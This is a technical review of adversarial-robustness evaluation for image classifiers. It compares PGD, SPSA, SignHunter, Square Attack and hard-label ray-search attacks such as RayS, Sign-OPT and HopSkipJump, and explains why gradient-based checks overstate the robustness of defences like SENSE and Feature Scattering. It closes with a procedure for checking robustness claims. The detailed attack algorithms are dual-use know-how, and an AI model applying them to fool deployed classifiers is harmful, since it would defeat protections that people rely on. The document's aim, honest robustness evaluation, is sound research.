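In the one-dimensional example, a step of 2ε takes x from 0 to the right-hand limit at 2. The slope there points left, so the next step takes x to −2, where the prediction flips. With momentum, this attack fails too. Under Croce and Hein's rule, which combines three quarters of the new move with a quarter of the previous one, the second step ends at −0.5, where the label is still correct. In their experiments, adding momentum to the large steps raised accuracy under attack from 51.29% to 54.17% for SENSE, from 57.31% to 61.15% for Feature Scattering and from 62.52% to 68.88% for Adversarial Interpolation. Even without momentum, accuracy under the large-step attack was 17 to 26 points above the AutoAttack results for all three models.

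## Why score-based query attacks and the usual checks miss them too

Score-based attacks were a poor safeguard against PGD's failures on SENSE, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation. Evaluators often run them alongside PGD because an attack that computes no gradient might succeed where a misleading gradient makes PGD fail. But a score-based attack still has to rank altered images, and it usually does so with the same surrogate losses that PGD uses.

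### How SPSA, SignHunter and Square Attack search

SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) is an optimisation method from 1992 that Uesato and colleagues turned into an attack. It estimates the gradient from pairs of queries. The attacker draws a vector v with +1 or −1 at random for every pixel value, moves the image a small distance δ along v and then the same distance the other way, and compares the two losses:

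$$\hat g=\frac{L(x+\delta v)-L(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\,v .$$

One estimate is very noisy, because it uses a single difference to estimate 3,072 slopes. The attacker therefore averages over many random vectors, moves the image in the direction of the average and clips it to the permitted range, as in PGD. This helps against a model with a step that has no derivative, since the attack needs only outputs. But if the true gradient is accurate and points the wrong way, a good estimate of it will too. In the one-dimensional example of imbalanced gradients, the margin is −1.9 at x = 0.1 and −2.1 at x = −0.1. SPSA estimates a slope of +1, which is exactly right, and gets stuck at the same point as PGD.

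SignHunter, by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2020), estimates only the sign of the gradient at each pixel value. It first raises every value by ε and measures the loss. Then it tries reversing the direction for the whole image, for each half, for each quarter and so on down to single values, and keeps a reversal only if the loss goes up.

Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2019), is a random search. It starts from a perturbation of vertical stripes of +ε and −ε. At each step it picks a square patch at random, sets the perturbation of each colour channel in the patch to +ε or −ε, and keeps the change only if the loss improves. The patches shrink as the search goes on.

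SignHunter and Square Attack would both solve the one-dimensional example, because they compare the two ends of the range, where the margins are −3 and +3.5. For an image, the range has 2^3072 corners instead of two ends, and these attacks move between corners through a series of changes that each improve the loss. If two distant patches fool the model together but each lowers the margin on its own, Square Attack will reject whichever it tries first.

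The loss determines which changes an attack keeps. Of versions A and C of the cat picture, SignHunter with cross-entropy would keep C, as Auto-PGD would. Square Attack with the margin loss would keep A, which the network almost classifies as a dog.

### Attacks with the same loss give similar results

Chen and Gu ran both query attacks on five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, using cross-entropy loss for SignHunter and margin loss for Square Attack. They also ran 100-step PGD with each loss. The table shows the models' accuracy under each attack on 1,000 test images at ε = 0.031.

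| Model | SignHunter, cross-entropy | PGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack, margin loss | PGD, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's model | 50.9% | 50.6% | 52.7% | 51.5% |
| TRADES | 56.1% | 56.3% | 56.1% | 55.3% |
| SENSE | 61.9% | 60.1% | 58.2% | 57.9% |
| Feature Scattering | 67.3% | 70.4% | 55.3% | 54.8% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.6% | 75.3% | 69.0% | 68.9% |

On Feature Scattering, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowers accuracy under the query attacks by 12 points and under PGD by almost 16. Access to the gradient changes accuracy by about 3 points with cross-entropy and half a point with the margin loss. The pattern is the same but smaller on Adversarial Interpolation, where the choice of loss changes accuracy by 5 to 6 points and access to the gradient changes it by less than 2.

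The pattern is weaker on SENSE. SignHunter and PGD on cross-entropy differ by 1.8 points although they use the same loss, while the two versions of PGD differ by 2.2. With 20 steps instead of 100, PGD on cross-entropy leaves 62.1% accuracy, almost the same as SignHunter, but PGD on the margin loss leaves 59.7%, which is further from Square Attack's result than with 100 steps. On Mądry's model and TRADES, all four attacks give accuracies within about two points of one another, as one would expect where both losses guide attacks well.

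Even the best of the four attacks left SENSE, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation with accuracy 18 to 32 points higher than AutoAttack did. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, but its gradient attacks must have found most of the extra adversarial examples. Ma and colleagues measured Adversarial Interpolation's accuracy at 37.53% under just a version of Auto-PGD that targets one wrong class after another, and at 36.46% under the whole AutoAttack ensemble.

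### Changing only the loss in SPSA

Similar numbers on a few models don't prove that the loss is the cause. Ma and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping the query attack and changing its loss. They first ran SPSA for 100 steps with a batch of 8,192 random vectors per step, or more than 800,000 queries per image. Then they repeated it with a loss designed to counter imbalanced gradients, which uses one term of the margin loss alone in the early steps and the full margin loss afterwards.

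The table shows the percentage of images that each model got wrong. The SPSA columns use 1,000 test images. For comparison, the last column shows a white-box attack's results with the same two-stage loss on the full test set.

| Model | SPSA | SPSA, balanced loss | White-box, balanced loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 24.8% | 40.3% | 54.9% |
| Feature Scattering | 28.2% | 45.6% | 57.8% |
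| SENSE | 37.9% | 48.8% | 60.1% |

These percentages include the 8% to 10% of images that the models misclassify without any attack. Excluding those, the new loss roughly doubled the number of images that SPSA made Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scattering misclassify, which closed about half of the gap to the white-box attack, or slightly more. Noise in SPSA's estimates probably explains the rest of the gap.

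This is the best evidence that the surrogate loss weakens query attacks, but the experiment has gaps. Ma and colleagues don't state which loss the plain SPSA attack used. If it was cross-entropy, some of the gain could come from the margin loss itself and not from the two stages. That share is probably small, because cross-entropy and the margin loss gave results within about 0.2 points of each other in their PGD runs on these three models. They also didn't test the new loss in SPSA on a model with balanced gradients, such as Mądry's, where it should help much less.

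### The five signs of obfuscated gradients

Evaluators have another safeguard, a list of warning signs that Athalye and colleagues drew up in their 2018 case study:

1. A one-step attack beats an iterative attack. The iterative attack should be stronger, so it has probably become stuck.
2. A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. The white-box attacker can do everything that the black-box attacker can, so the gradient must be getting in the way.
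3. An attack without a limit fails on some images. Such an attacker can replace the whole picture, so no classifier should survive.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest drawing at least 100,000 samples.
5. A larger ε does not make the attack more successful.

Ma and colleagues applied the list to SENSE, Feature Scattering, Adversarial Interpolation and Bilateral Adversarial Training. Their results are again the percentage of images each model got wrong, except in the last column, which covers 1,000 images per model on which PGD had already failed.

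| Model | FGSM (one step) | PGD | PGD, ε = 255/255 | Transfer | SPSA | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 23.06% | 27.52% | 100% | 10.89% | 24.80% | 0% |
| Feature Scattering | 22.60% | 31.36% | 100% | 11.11% | 28.20% | 0% |
| Bilateral | 28.90% | 39.05% | 100% | 9.23% | 36.00% | 0% |
| SENSE | 27.29% | 40.14% | 100% | 9.90% | 37.90% | 0% |

PGD beats the one-step attack, the transfer attack and SPSA on every model. It succeeds on every image when the perturbation limit is removed, and Ma and colleagues also use this result as their test for the fifth sign. Random sampling finds no adversarial examples. By this checklist, none of the four models masks its gradients, yet PGD overstated their robust accuracy by at least 24 to 36 points, judging by AutoAttack.

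The first, third and fifth signs reveal gradients that carry no usable information. The ballot classifiers of Mahmood and colleagues, whose gradients round to zero, would show the third sign. Imbalanced gradients do carry information, so more steps and a larger ε still help the attack, though not enough at 8/255.

The random sampling test is weak because it would miss adversarial examples whether or not the gradient is useful for finding them. Ma and colleagues drew 100,000 random points around each of their 1,000 images and found no adversarial examples. Yet AutoAttack's results imply that at least 40% to 50% of the images that survive PGD have adversarial examples within the perturbation limit.

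The transfer test is even less informative. Ma and colleagues built their transferred examples on substitute models without adversarial training, and adversarially trained models generally resist such examples, as Mądry's model did. Adversarial Interpolation gets 9.75% of the clean images wrong, so the transfer attack raised its error rate by about one percentage point, and it didn't raise Bilateral's at all.

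The second sign also depends on which black-box attack the evaluator picks. SPSA was weaker than PGD on all four models. But in Chen and Gu's experiments, Square Attack with the margin loss beat PGD with cross-entropy by 15 points on Feature Scattering and by 6 on Adversarial Interpolation. An evaluator who used Square Attack instead of SPSA would therefore have seen the second sign on these two models. Switching PGD to the margin loss would then have made the sign disappear, even though many adversarial examples were still undiscovered. Testing a model with RayS amounts to looking for the second sign with a black-box attack that does not maximize a surrogate loss.

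Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might not cover every case of masking, but other researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did so and offers a counterexample from one of them, parametric noise injection. This defence adds random noise inside the network, at a strength learned during training. According to its designers, it shows none of the five signs.

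Popovic and colleagues trained a network on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a limit of 4/255. Its accuracy under 10-step PGD was 50.94% without the noise and 60.60% with it, an apparent gain of almost ten points. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step of the attack, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.50%, lower than without it. All 16 combinations of network, noise type and limit that they tried did worse under the averaged PGD attack than their noise-free counterparts.

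They relied on the designers' paper for the claim that the defence passes the checklist, and did not rerun the five tests. Their remedy, averaging over the noise, does not help with a deterministic adversarially trained network, because every draw produces the same gradient. The four models that Ma and colleagues tested are the more relevant counterexamples for such networks.

### How recent papers argue that masking is absent

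Papers from 2025 and 2026 still rely on parts of the checklist. One common argument is that the defence contains nothing that could break a gradient. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) argues that attackers receive "valid first-order gradients" from its model, which links images with text, because the forward computation has no random or non-differentiable defence. This is a good reason to rule out shattered and stochastic gradients, but it applies equally to SENSE, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation, which are also ordinary differentiable networks.

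*Fluently Lying* (2026) points out that white-box attacks affect the object detector it studies, but transfer attacks hardly do. The same was true of all four models in the checklist experiment. *Fluently Lying* leaves query attacks to future work.

Many papers check for false robustness by running the attack for longer. *MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) trains networks on adversarial examples saved from earlier rounds of training. Raising PGD from 40 to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy from 52.23% to 52.10%, and 20 restarts of the 40-step attack lowered it to 51.82%. The paper concludes that the model is free of gradient obfuscation. Such small drops show that running this attack longer would find little more, but they don't rule out that a different attack would succeed. On Adversarial Interpolation, a thousandfold increase in computation lowered accuracy by less than two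 points.

Mahdi and colleagues have better evidence elsewhere in their paper, from a version of the model that they trained for longer. AutoAttack gave 49.79% for this version, and PGD with five restarts gave 52.97%. The 3.2-point difference is close to the 2.9 points for TRADES in the same comparison, so there is no reason to suspect a large overestimate.

Extra steps are still worth running, because they expose attacks that stopped too early. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) studied defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. At ε = 4/255, one of these kept 36.10% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD but only 19.22% under 400. Another kept about 78% under 400 steps even at 16/255. Replacing its gradient with random noise barely changed the result, so the gradient was useless to the attacker. Using the gradient of a second network, trained to imitate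 the compressor, reduced the defence's accuracy at 4/255 to 0.98%.

They also argue that if a model fails at a large ε, its robustness at a small ε is more likely to be real. *Divided We Fall* (2025) similarly argues, for a defence that combines several networks, that a steady fall in accuracy with larger ε and more steps is inconsistent with masking. Such a fall is evidence against a gradient that is pure noise. But all four models that Ma and colleagues tested fail completely at a large enough ε, and their measured accuracy at 8/255 still greatly overstated their robustness. Nearly all the attacks that Räber and colleagues ran also used cross-entropy, so they could have missed a weakness specific to that loss.

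*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) has a passage headed "Certifying the absence of gradient obfuscation", but it gives evidence rather than a proof. The model is a CIFAR-10 classifier, with attacks limited by the L2 (straight-line) distance between the original and altered images. The first piece of evidence is that AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients and so isn't affected by bad ones. This is correct, and Square Attack does expose some TRADES training runs as falsely robust, but it can still fail when the loss is misleading.

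The paper also plots the cross-entropy loss around two test images. The loss rises smoothly from each original image to the adversarial example that PGD found, but it is likely to do so along any path PGD has already followed, and the plot shows only two of the 3,072 directions. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack is more persuasive. It is only 0.4 points for this model, compared with 3.55 for one competing method and more than 20 for SENSE, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation.

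An improvement can also look smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module that rescales the signals inside a network and is designed to be differentiable, to avoid obfuscated gradients. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the module raises accuracy under 100-step PGD by 9.5 points, from 47.51% to 57.01%, but accuracy under AutoAttack by only 3 points, from 44.28% to 47.28%. That is still the best AutoAttack result of the nine methods in the paper's comparison, but the gap between PGD and AutoAttack grows from about 3 points to almost 10. The module also lowers the network's average confidence on images it classifies correctly under PGD, from about 81% to 61%. Label smoothing lowers confidence too, so the wider gap may have a similar cause.

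## How a hard-label attack finds the decision boundary

Hard-label attacks measure how far the original image can move in a chosen direction before the model's predicted class changes. They don't rank images that the model still classifies correctly, because those images all get the same label.

### Distance in place of a loss

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, write this distance as

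$$g(d)=\inf\Big\{r>0:\ f\Big(x+r\,\frac{d}{\|d\|}\Big)\neq y\Big\},$$

where d is the direction and inf stands for the smallest such r. If the model never errs along the ray, g(d) is infinite. Chen and Gu use the same quantity for RayS, although their formula, read literally, picks out the radii at which the model is still right.

The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest g. If g is measured in the L-infinity norm, its smallest value is the distance to the nearest misclassified image. Apart from ties exactly on the boundary, an adversarial example exists within the limit if and only if that distance is at most ε. The attacker therefore needs no surrogate loss, because g already measures the distance that the threat model limits.

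This also makes candidates easy to compare. If one ray reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.05 and another at 0.04, the second is better, whatever probabilities the model gives to the ten classes. The cat pictures that cross-entropy ranked badly were all ones the model still classified correctly, and a hard-label attack never has to rank those. Chen and Gu offer this as a partial explanation of why RayS finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, and note that it applies to every hard-label attack.

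Scaling the logits doesn't change g, and gradients that round to zero don't stop the attack. Label smoothing can change g only by moving the boundary, which would be a real change in robustness.

The distance is still related to the margin loss. Let h(d, r) be the correct logit minus the largest wrong one at distance r along d. On the boundary the two logits are equal, so h(d, g(d)) = 0. Differentiating this with respect to d gives

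$$\nabla g(d)=-\,\frac{\nabla_d\,h(d,r)}{\partial h/\partial r}\Bigg|_{r=g(d)} .$$

h decreases as the ray leaves the correct class, so the denominator is negative and the gradient of g is a positive multiple of the gradient of h. Ma, Xu and colleagues prove this proportionality and use it in their own attack.

PGD on the margin loss and a hard-label search can therefore depend on the gradient of the same function at different points. PGD follows the gradient from the original image, where imbalanced gradients may steer it in the wrong direction. A hard-label search depends on the gradient where the ray crosses the boundary. That gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so it correctly indicates which small turn of the ray would shorten the distance along it to the boundary.

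The one-dimensional example of imbalanced gradients has only two directions, so the attacker can try both. Moving right never changes the predicted class, so g is infinite in that direction. Moving left to x = −2 gives a wrong class, so the boundary lies between 0 and −2, and a binary search can find it. The midpoint, −1, is still classified correctly, but −1.5 and −1.25 are not. The search converges to −1.125, so g is 1.125, which is within the limit of 2. Because the attack uses only labels, it is unaffected by the dip in the margin that sent PGD to the right.

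### The RayS search

Chen and Gu restrict RayS to sign directions, in which every entry of d is +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount. These directions lead to the corners of the L-infinity limit. If the loss were a linear function of the image, its maximum within the limit would lie at a corner, and Moon and colleagues observed in 2019 that the solutions PGD finds also lie mostly at corners. For CIFAR-10 this still leaves 2^3072 directions, or about 10^925, which is too many to try them all.

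RayS searches them greedily. It starts from the direction with every sign positive and an infinite best radius, then repeats four steps:

1. Take the best direction so far and flip the signs in one block of entries.
2. Make a fast check, which is a single query at the current best radius along the new direction. If the model still predicts the correct class there, drop the new direction.
3. If the class is wrong, use binary search to find where it changes, and keep the new direction with its shorter radius.
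4. Move to the next block. After the last block, cut the image into twice as many blocks and start again.

A model with four pixel values shows the procedure. Suppose that the attacker changes them by δ₁ to δ₄ and that the margin loss is

$$-0.3+4\delta_1-\delta_2-3\delta_3+2\delta_4 .$$

Along a sign direction d, this expression becomes −0.3 + rS, where S = 4d₁ − d₂ − 3d₃ + 2d₄ and r is the size of the change to each pixel value. If S is positive, the model misclassifies the image once r exceeds 0.3/S. If S is zero or negative, no change in that direction causes an error. The attacker sees only the model's labels, not any of these values.

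| Entries flipped | Direction tried | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | (−, −, −, −) | −2 | No boundary |
| 1 and 2 | (−, −, +, +) | −4 | No boundary |
| 3 and 4 | (+, +, −, −) | 4 | New best radius, 0.075 |
| 1 | (−, +, −, −) | −4 | Fails the fast check |
| 2 | (+, −, −, −) | 6 | New best radius, 0.05 |
| 3 | (+, −, +, −) | 0 | Fails the fast check |
| 4 | (+, −, −, +) | 10 | New best radius, 0.03 |

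Seven fast checks lead to an adversarial example at distance 0.03, just inside the usual limit of 0.031. No other direction does better, because every term of S is now positive. In a linear model like this one, whether flipping a sign helps doesn't depend on the other signs, so trying each sign once always finds the best direction. In a neural network it can depend on them, so a single pass may miss the best direction.

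### Units, binary search and a misprint

Chen and Gu divide each direction by its L2 length before they measure the radius. A sign direction with 3,072 entries has length √3072, or about 55.4, so an L-infinity distance of 0.031 corresponds to a radius of about 1.72 in their algorithm. Dividing that radius by 55.4 converts it back to an L-infinity distance, which can then be compared with ε.

The binary search keeps an inner radius, where the model's prediction is correct, and an outer radius, where it is wrong, so the boundary lies between them. It queries the model at the midpoint, which becomes the new inner radius if the prediction is correct and the new outer radius if it is wrong. The search stops when the two radii are close enough and returns the outer one, where the prediction is wrong.

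The pseudocode in Chen and Gu's paper has these two branches the wrong way round. Suppose the current radius is 1.72 and the new direction crosses the boundary at 1.50. The model still classifies the image at the midpoint, 0.86, correctly, so the printed rule makes 0.86 the outer radius. Every image inside that radius is also classified correctly, so the search shrinks to zero and reports a correctly classified image as an adversarial example at almost no distance. If the boundary is at 0.50 instead, the printed rule moves the inner radius outwards until it meets 1.72, and the search misses the improvement.

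A literal implementation could therefore make any model look as if it had no robustness. Running the model again on every image the attack returns would expose this kind of mistake. The block counter in the pseudocode is also wrong and, taken literally, never gets past the first stage. Chen and Gu's released code is correct on both points.

In the released code, the search stops when the two radii are within 0.001 of each other. That is about 0.00002 per pixel value, or less than a two-hundredth of one brightness level. A search that starts from a radius of 1.72 takes 11 queries, and the first search, which covers the whole range of possible pixel values, takes 16.

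The fast check saves queries because most flips don't help, and it rejects each of those with one query instead of 11 or more.

### Blocks, from coarse to fine

RayS begins with large blocks of pixel values because neighbouring pixels often need to change in the same direction. It flips the whole image first, then each half, each quarter and so on, until every block is a single value. Starting with single values would be slow, because flipping one hardly changes the distance to the boundary.

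For CIFAR-10, the first twelve stages have 1, 2, 4, up to 2,048 blocks, for a total of 4,095 fast checks. Another doubling would give more blocks than the image's 3,072 pixel values, so the last stage has one block per value. Going through all block sizes once therefore takes 7,167 fast checks, plus the binary searches for the flips that pass. If every flip needed an 11-query search instead of a fast check, this would take almost 79,000 queries.

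The released code needs slightly fewer checks because it rounds block sizes up. It uses 1,536 blocks of two values instead of the 2,048 blocks of one and a half values in the count above, which brings the total to 6,655. After the first pass, the code keeps flipping single values until it runs out of queries.

The code lays the image out as one long row of numbers and cuts that row into equal runs, so the blocks are not squares. PyTorch, the library the code uses, normally stores all the red values first, then the green and then the blue. The first of the two half-image blocks then contains the whole red channel and the top half of the green one. Near the end of the search, a block of three values covers three neighbouring pixels in one colour.

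RayS nominally starts from the all-positive direction but never measures it, because it flips the whole direction before its first query. The best radius is still infinite at that point, and the code clips pixel values to the permitted range, so the model receives a completely black image. If the model misclassifies this image, RayS searches for how far it must evenly darken the original image to change the label.

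Chen and Gu's RayS has no step size or random starting point, and the user sets only the maximum number of queries. An evaluator therefore can't weaken the attack by choosing a bad step size, as can happen with PGD, but can still stop it too early.

### What the search guarantees

Chen and Gu prove that, with enough queries, RayS ends at a local optimum, where no single sign flip would bring the boundary closer. Their proof is that if one did, the algorithm would find it on its next pass over the single values and would not have stopped. In practice, a run has reached this point only when 3,072 single flips in a row, one for each value, have failed.

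This guarantee is much weaker than a guarantee of finding the nearest boundary. As with the patches in Square Attack, two flips may help only when made together, and RayS would then reject each one when it tries them separately. The proof also doesn't cover directions in which some pixel values change less than others.

The proof also assumes that the fast check recognises every improvement. This holds only if a ray that has left the correct class is not back inside it at the current radius. Suppose the best L-infinity radius so far is 0.05, and along a new direction the model is wrong between 0.02 and 0.03 but right again from 0.03 to 0.06. The new direction has g = 0.02, a large improvement, but the fast check tests only the point at 0.05, where the model is correct, and so discards the direction.

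Binary search can also overestimate the distance to the boundary. If a ray crosses the boundary several times, the search may find a crossing further out than the first. Both errors make the model look more robust than it is. Neither can produce a false adversarial example, because a correct implementation returns only images that the model has already misclassified. The measured distance is therefore an upper bound on the true distance, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

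### Boundary Attack, OPT, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump

Earlier hard-label attacks also work at the decision boundary, but most treat the direction as continuous and use many queries to estimate a gradient.

Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in 2018, starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, however different that image is from the original one. It then takes random steps along the decision boundary while moving towards the original image. It makes little use of the results of earlier queries and needs a great many queries.

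OPT, by Cheng and colleagues (2019), was the attack that recast the problem as minimising g. The label jumps, but g changes smoothly wherever the boundary is smooth, so an attacker can estimate its slope. OPT turns the direction θ slightly towards a random vector u and computes

$$\frac{g(\theta+\sigma u)-g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,u ,$$

where σ is a small number. Each value of g requires a binary search. At 11 queries per search, an estimate from 200 random vectors would cost more than 2,000 queries, and the attack needs many such estimates.

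Sign-OPT, which Cheng and colleagues published in 2020, needs only one query per random vector. It keeps the radius at g(θ), turns the ray slightly toward the random vector and checks the predicted label. If the label is correct, the boundary is farther away in the new direction, and if it is wrong, the boundary is closer. Sign-OPT adds up the results from many random vectors to estimate a gradient. RayS uses the same test as its fast check, but accepts or rejects a direction based on each result.

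The estimate is cheap but rough. For a version of Sign-OPT with q perpendicular random vectors in n dimensions, Ma, Xu and colleagues derive the expected cosine between the estimated gradient and the true one. When n is large, it is approximately

$$\mathbb E[\cos]\approx\sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi n}} .$$

The cosine is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one. With the usual 200 vectors, the formula gives about 0.20 for a CIFAR-10 image. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the same number of queries gives only 0.03.

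HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2020), estimates which way the boundary faces by querying many random points around a boundary point and averaging the answers. It then takes a step further into the wrong class. A binary search towards the original image brings it back to the boundary, closer to the original image if the estimate was good. In the settings that Ma, Xu and colleagues list, each estimate starts with 100 queries and may use up to 10,000.

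In 2020, Chen and Gu compared RayS with three of these attacks on networks without adversarial training. They gave each attack 10,000 queries per image and used 1,000 images that the network classified correctly. The table shows the share of images for which each attack found an adversarial example within the L-infinity limit.

| Network and limit | OPT | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
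| MNIST, 7 layers, ε = 0.3 | 20.9% | 62.8% | 91.2% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, ε = 0.031 | 31.0% | 60.1% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, ε = 0.05 | 14.2% | 36.0% | 19.9% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, Inception V3, ε = 0.05 | 21.9% | 39.9% | 23.7% | 98.9% |

The differences are very large on ImageNet. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, HopSkipJump succeeds almost as often as RayS but needs a median of 714 queries per success, compared with 343.5 for RayS. In the same study, HopSkipJump did much worse than RayS on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models.

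The query counts can be misleading because they include only the images on which an attack succeeded. On ResNet-50, HopSkipJump has a lower median than RayS, 183 queries against 296, but it succeeded on only the easiest fifth of the images. Chen and Gu also point out that the comparison disadvantages the older attacks, which were designed for the L2 distance and only later adapted to L-infinity. Changing a few pixels a lot can keep the L2 distance small, but the L-infinity limit forbids such large changes.

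White-box PGD broke every image on all four networks. Where the gradient is a good guide, RayS has nothing to add to it.

### Ray search in 2025 and 2026

Most later work tries to reach the same distance with fewer queries. Prior-OPT, an attack by Ma, Xu and colleagues, does this with surrogate models (other networks whose weights the attacker has). It finds the surrogate's boundary along the current ray and computes the gradient of the surrogate's margin there. It adds this direction to the random ones and measures how much it helps on the target model, so a poor surrogate gets little weight. By their analysis, one surrogate gradient improves the gradient estimate for a CIFAR-10 image if its cosine with the true gradient exceeds roughly 0.014.

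The random directions remain necessary. In a test on GC ViT, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, Ma, Xu and colleagues removed them and used only the gradients of a single surrogate. The average L2 distance was about 51 after 5,000 queries and no lower after 20,000. Sign-OPT, which uses only random directions, reached 13.2.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) add momentum to the search in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*. Their attack, ARS-OPT, estimates the gradient slightly ahead of the current direction, where its earlier steps are leading. PARS-OPT also uses surrogate gradients. The table gives the average L2 distance from 1,000 ImageNet photographs to the adversarial examples found after 10,000 queries, and a lower distance means a stronger attack.

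| Attack | Surrogate models | Inception-v4 | Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | None | 8.79 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | None | 9.30 | 7.21 |
| ARS-OPT in a smaller search space | None | 3.92 | 3.99 |
| Prior-OPT | Two | 3.12 | 4.90 |
| PARS-OPT | Two | 3.05 | 3.23 |

Momentum alone improves results on one network and slightly worsens them on the other. Searching a 9,408-dimensional space instead of the full image helps far more, as do the surrogates. Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method converges faster than Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex, and so has no misleading local minima, but this isn't guaranteed for a neural network.

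Both groups also attacked defended models under the L2 distance. Ma, Xu and colleagues report that Prior-OPT with two adversarially trained surrogates did best against Mądry's method and TRADES on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues report the best results for their attacks against adversarially trained ImageNet models and MIMIR, a newer defence that ranked at the top of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models.

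These gains don't carry over reliably to L-infinity. On ViT, another ImageNet classifier, Ma, Xu and colleagues found that Prior-OPT with two surrogates reached a smaller average L-infinity distance than Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries (0.217 against 0.302) but a larger one after 10,000 (0.106 against 0.064). All four averages are above 0.05, the limit within which RayS broke almost every image on ResNet-50, a different undefended network. RayS is still a better starting point than these L2 attacks for checking an L-infinity claim.

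Prior-OPT also takes longer than Sign-OPT for the same number of queries. On a V100 graphics card, Sign-OPT took 88 to 197 seconds to make 10,000 queries on one ImageNet photograph, depending on the target network. Prior-OPT with one surrogate took 203 to 476 seconds.

*ADBA* (2024) keeps the sign directions of RayS but avoids most of the binary searches by comparing directions in pairs. It flips two neighbouring blocks of signs separately and queries both resulting directions at the current radius. If only one fools the model, the attack keeps that direction without measuring its exact distance to the boundary. If both do, it shrinks the radius until one fails. ADBA beat four earlier hard-label attacks on six ImageNet networks.

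*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DPAttack, which starts from a better direction. Without querying the model, it builds a pattern of signs from the spatial frequencies in the clean image, from broad areas to fine texture. It then flips regions that follow this pattern. The equal blocks used by RayS and ADBA can cut through such regions and combine pixels that need opposite changes, so their effects partly cancel. In the four-pixel example, flipping the third and fourth entries together raised S by only 2, because the third added 6 and the fourth subtracted 4. Liu and colleagues report higher success rates and fewer queries than earlier hard-label attacks on both standard and adversarially trained models, particularly when the attacker can make only a few queries.

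They also argue that searches like RayS approximate the gradient sign that FGSM uses. In their analysis of the block-wise search, the relevant gradient is the one at the current boundary point, not the one at the original image. A misleading gradient around the original image therefore doesn't determine which flips RayS accepts, so RayS can still expose models on which even PGD fails.

Their bound also implies that, under its most favourable constant, an attacker guessing at random would need about 1.5 × 10^13 independent draws for a 50% chance of finding a sign direction whose cosine with the gradient of a CIFAR-10 image is at least 0.1. RayS improves one direction step by step instead of drawing directions independently, so this figure does not estimate how many queries it needs.

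Finding a first boundary is harder when the attacker wants one particular wrong class. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured this by scanning 200 radii along each direction. On ImageNet, directions based on a random image from another class reached the target class 0.5% of the time, compared with 10.1% for directions based on an image of the target class. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 21.5% and 38.7%. The GuidedRay attack therefore creates many varied directions from images of the target class, tests each with one query and passes the first one that reaches the target class to the RayS search. It had a higher success rate than five other hard-label attacks at every budget from 500 to 5,000 queries, including on models trained with Mądry's method or TRADES.

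Any wrong class is enough to refute a robustness claim, so an evaluator doesn't need a targeted attack. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn could still help, because it gives the search nine different starting directions, while RayS has only one. GuidedRay's success rates on models trained with Mądry's method and TRADES show that it is efficient on models whose robustness figures have largely held up, but they don't show how well it would expose a falsely robust model.

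## Running the check and reading the gap

RayS uses no surrogate loss, so it can find adversarial examples on models where PGD and score-based attacks fail together. To use it as a check, an evaluator runs PGD and RayS on the same images and looks for those that only RayS broke, meaning that only RayS found an adversarial example within the limit. The check has six steps:

1. Write down the threat model: the norm, ε and the scale of the pixel values.
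2. Choose the test images and save their indices, so that every attack runs on the same ones.
3. Run PGD with the cross-entropy loss and again with the margin loss. Count an image as broken if either run succeeds.
4. Run the hard-label attack with the same ε.
5. Verify every reported success by running the model again on the altered image.
6. Compare the results image by image, and count the images that only the hard-label attack broke.

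Most of these steps follow 2019 advice from Carlini and colleagues, who recommend trying at least one hard-label attack and comparing attacks on each image as well as on average. They also warn against following any checklist blindly, and think some useless defences would pass every item on theirs.

### Setting up the attacks

The evaluator should use exactly the limit in the claim. The two customary limits are 0.031 and 8/255, which is about 0.0314, so an image whose nearest boundary lies at 0.0312 is robust only under the first. The evaluator must also test the same network that the claim describes, because two networks trained by the same method can differ by several points. RayS left 50.7% accuracy on Mądry's original network and 54.0% on a version that Chen and Gu retrained.

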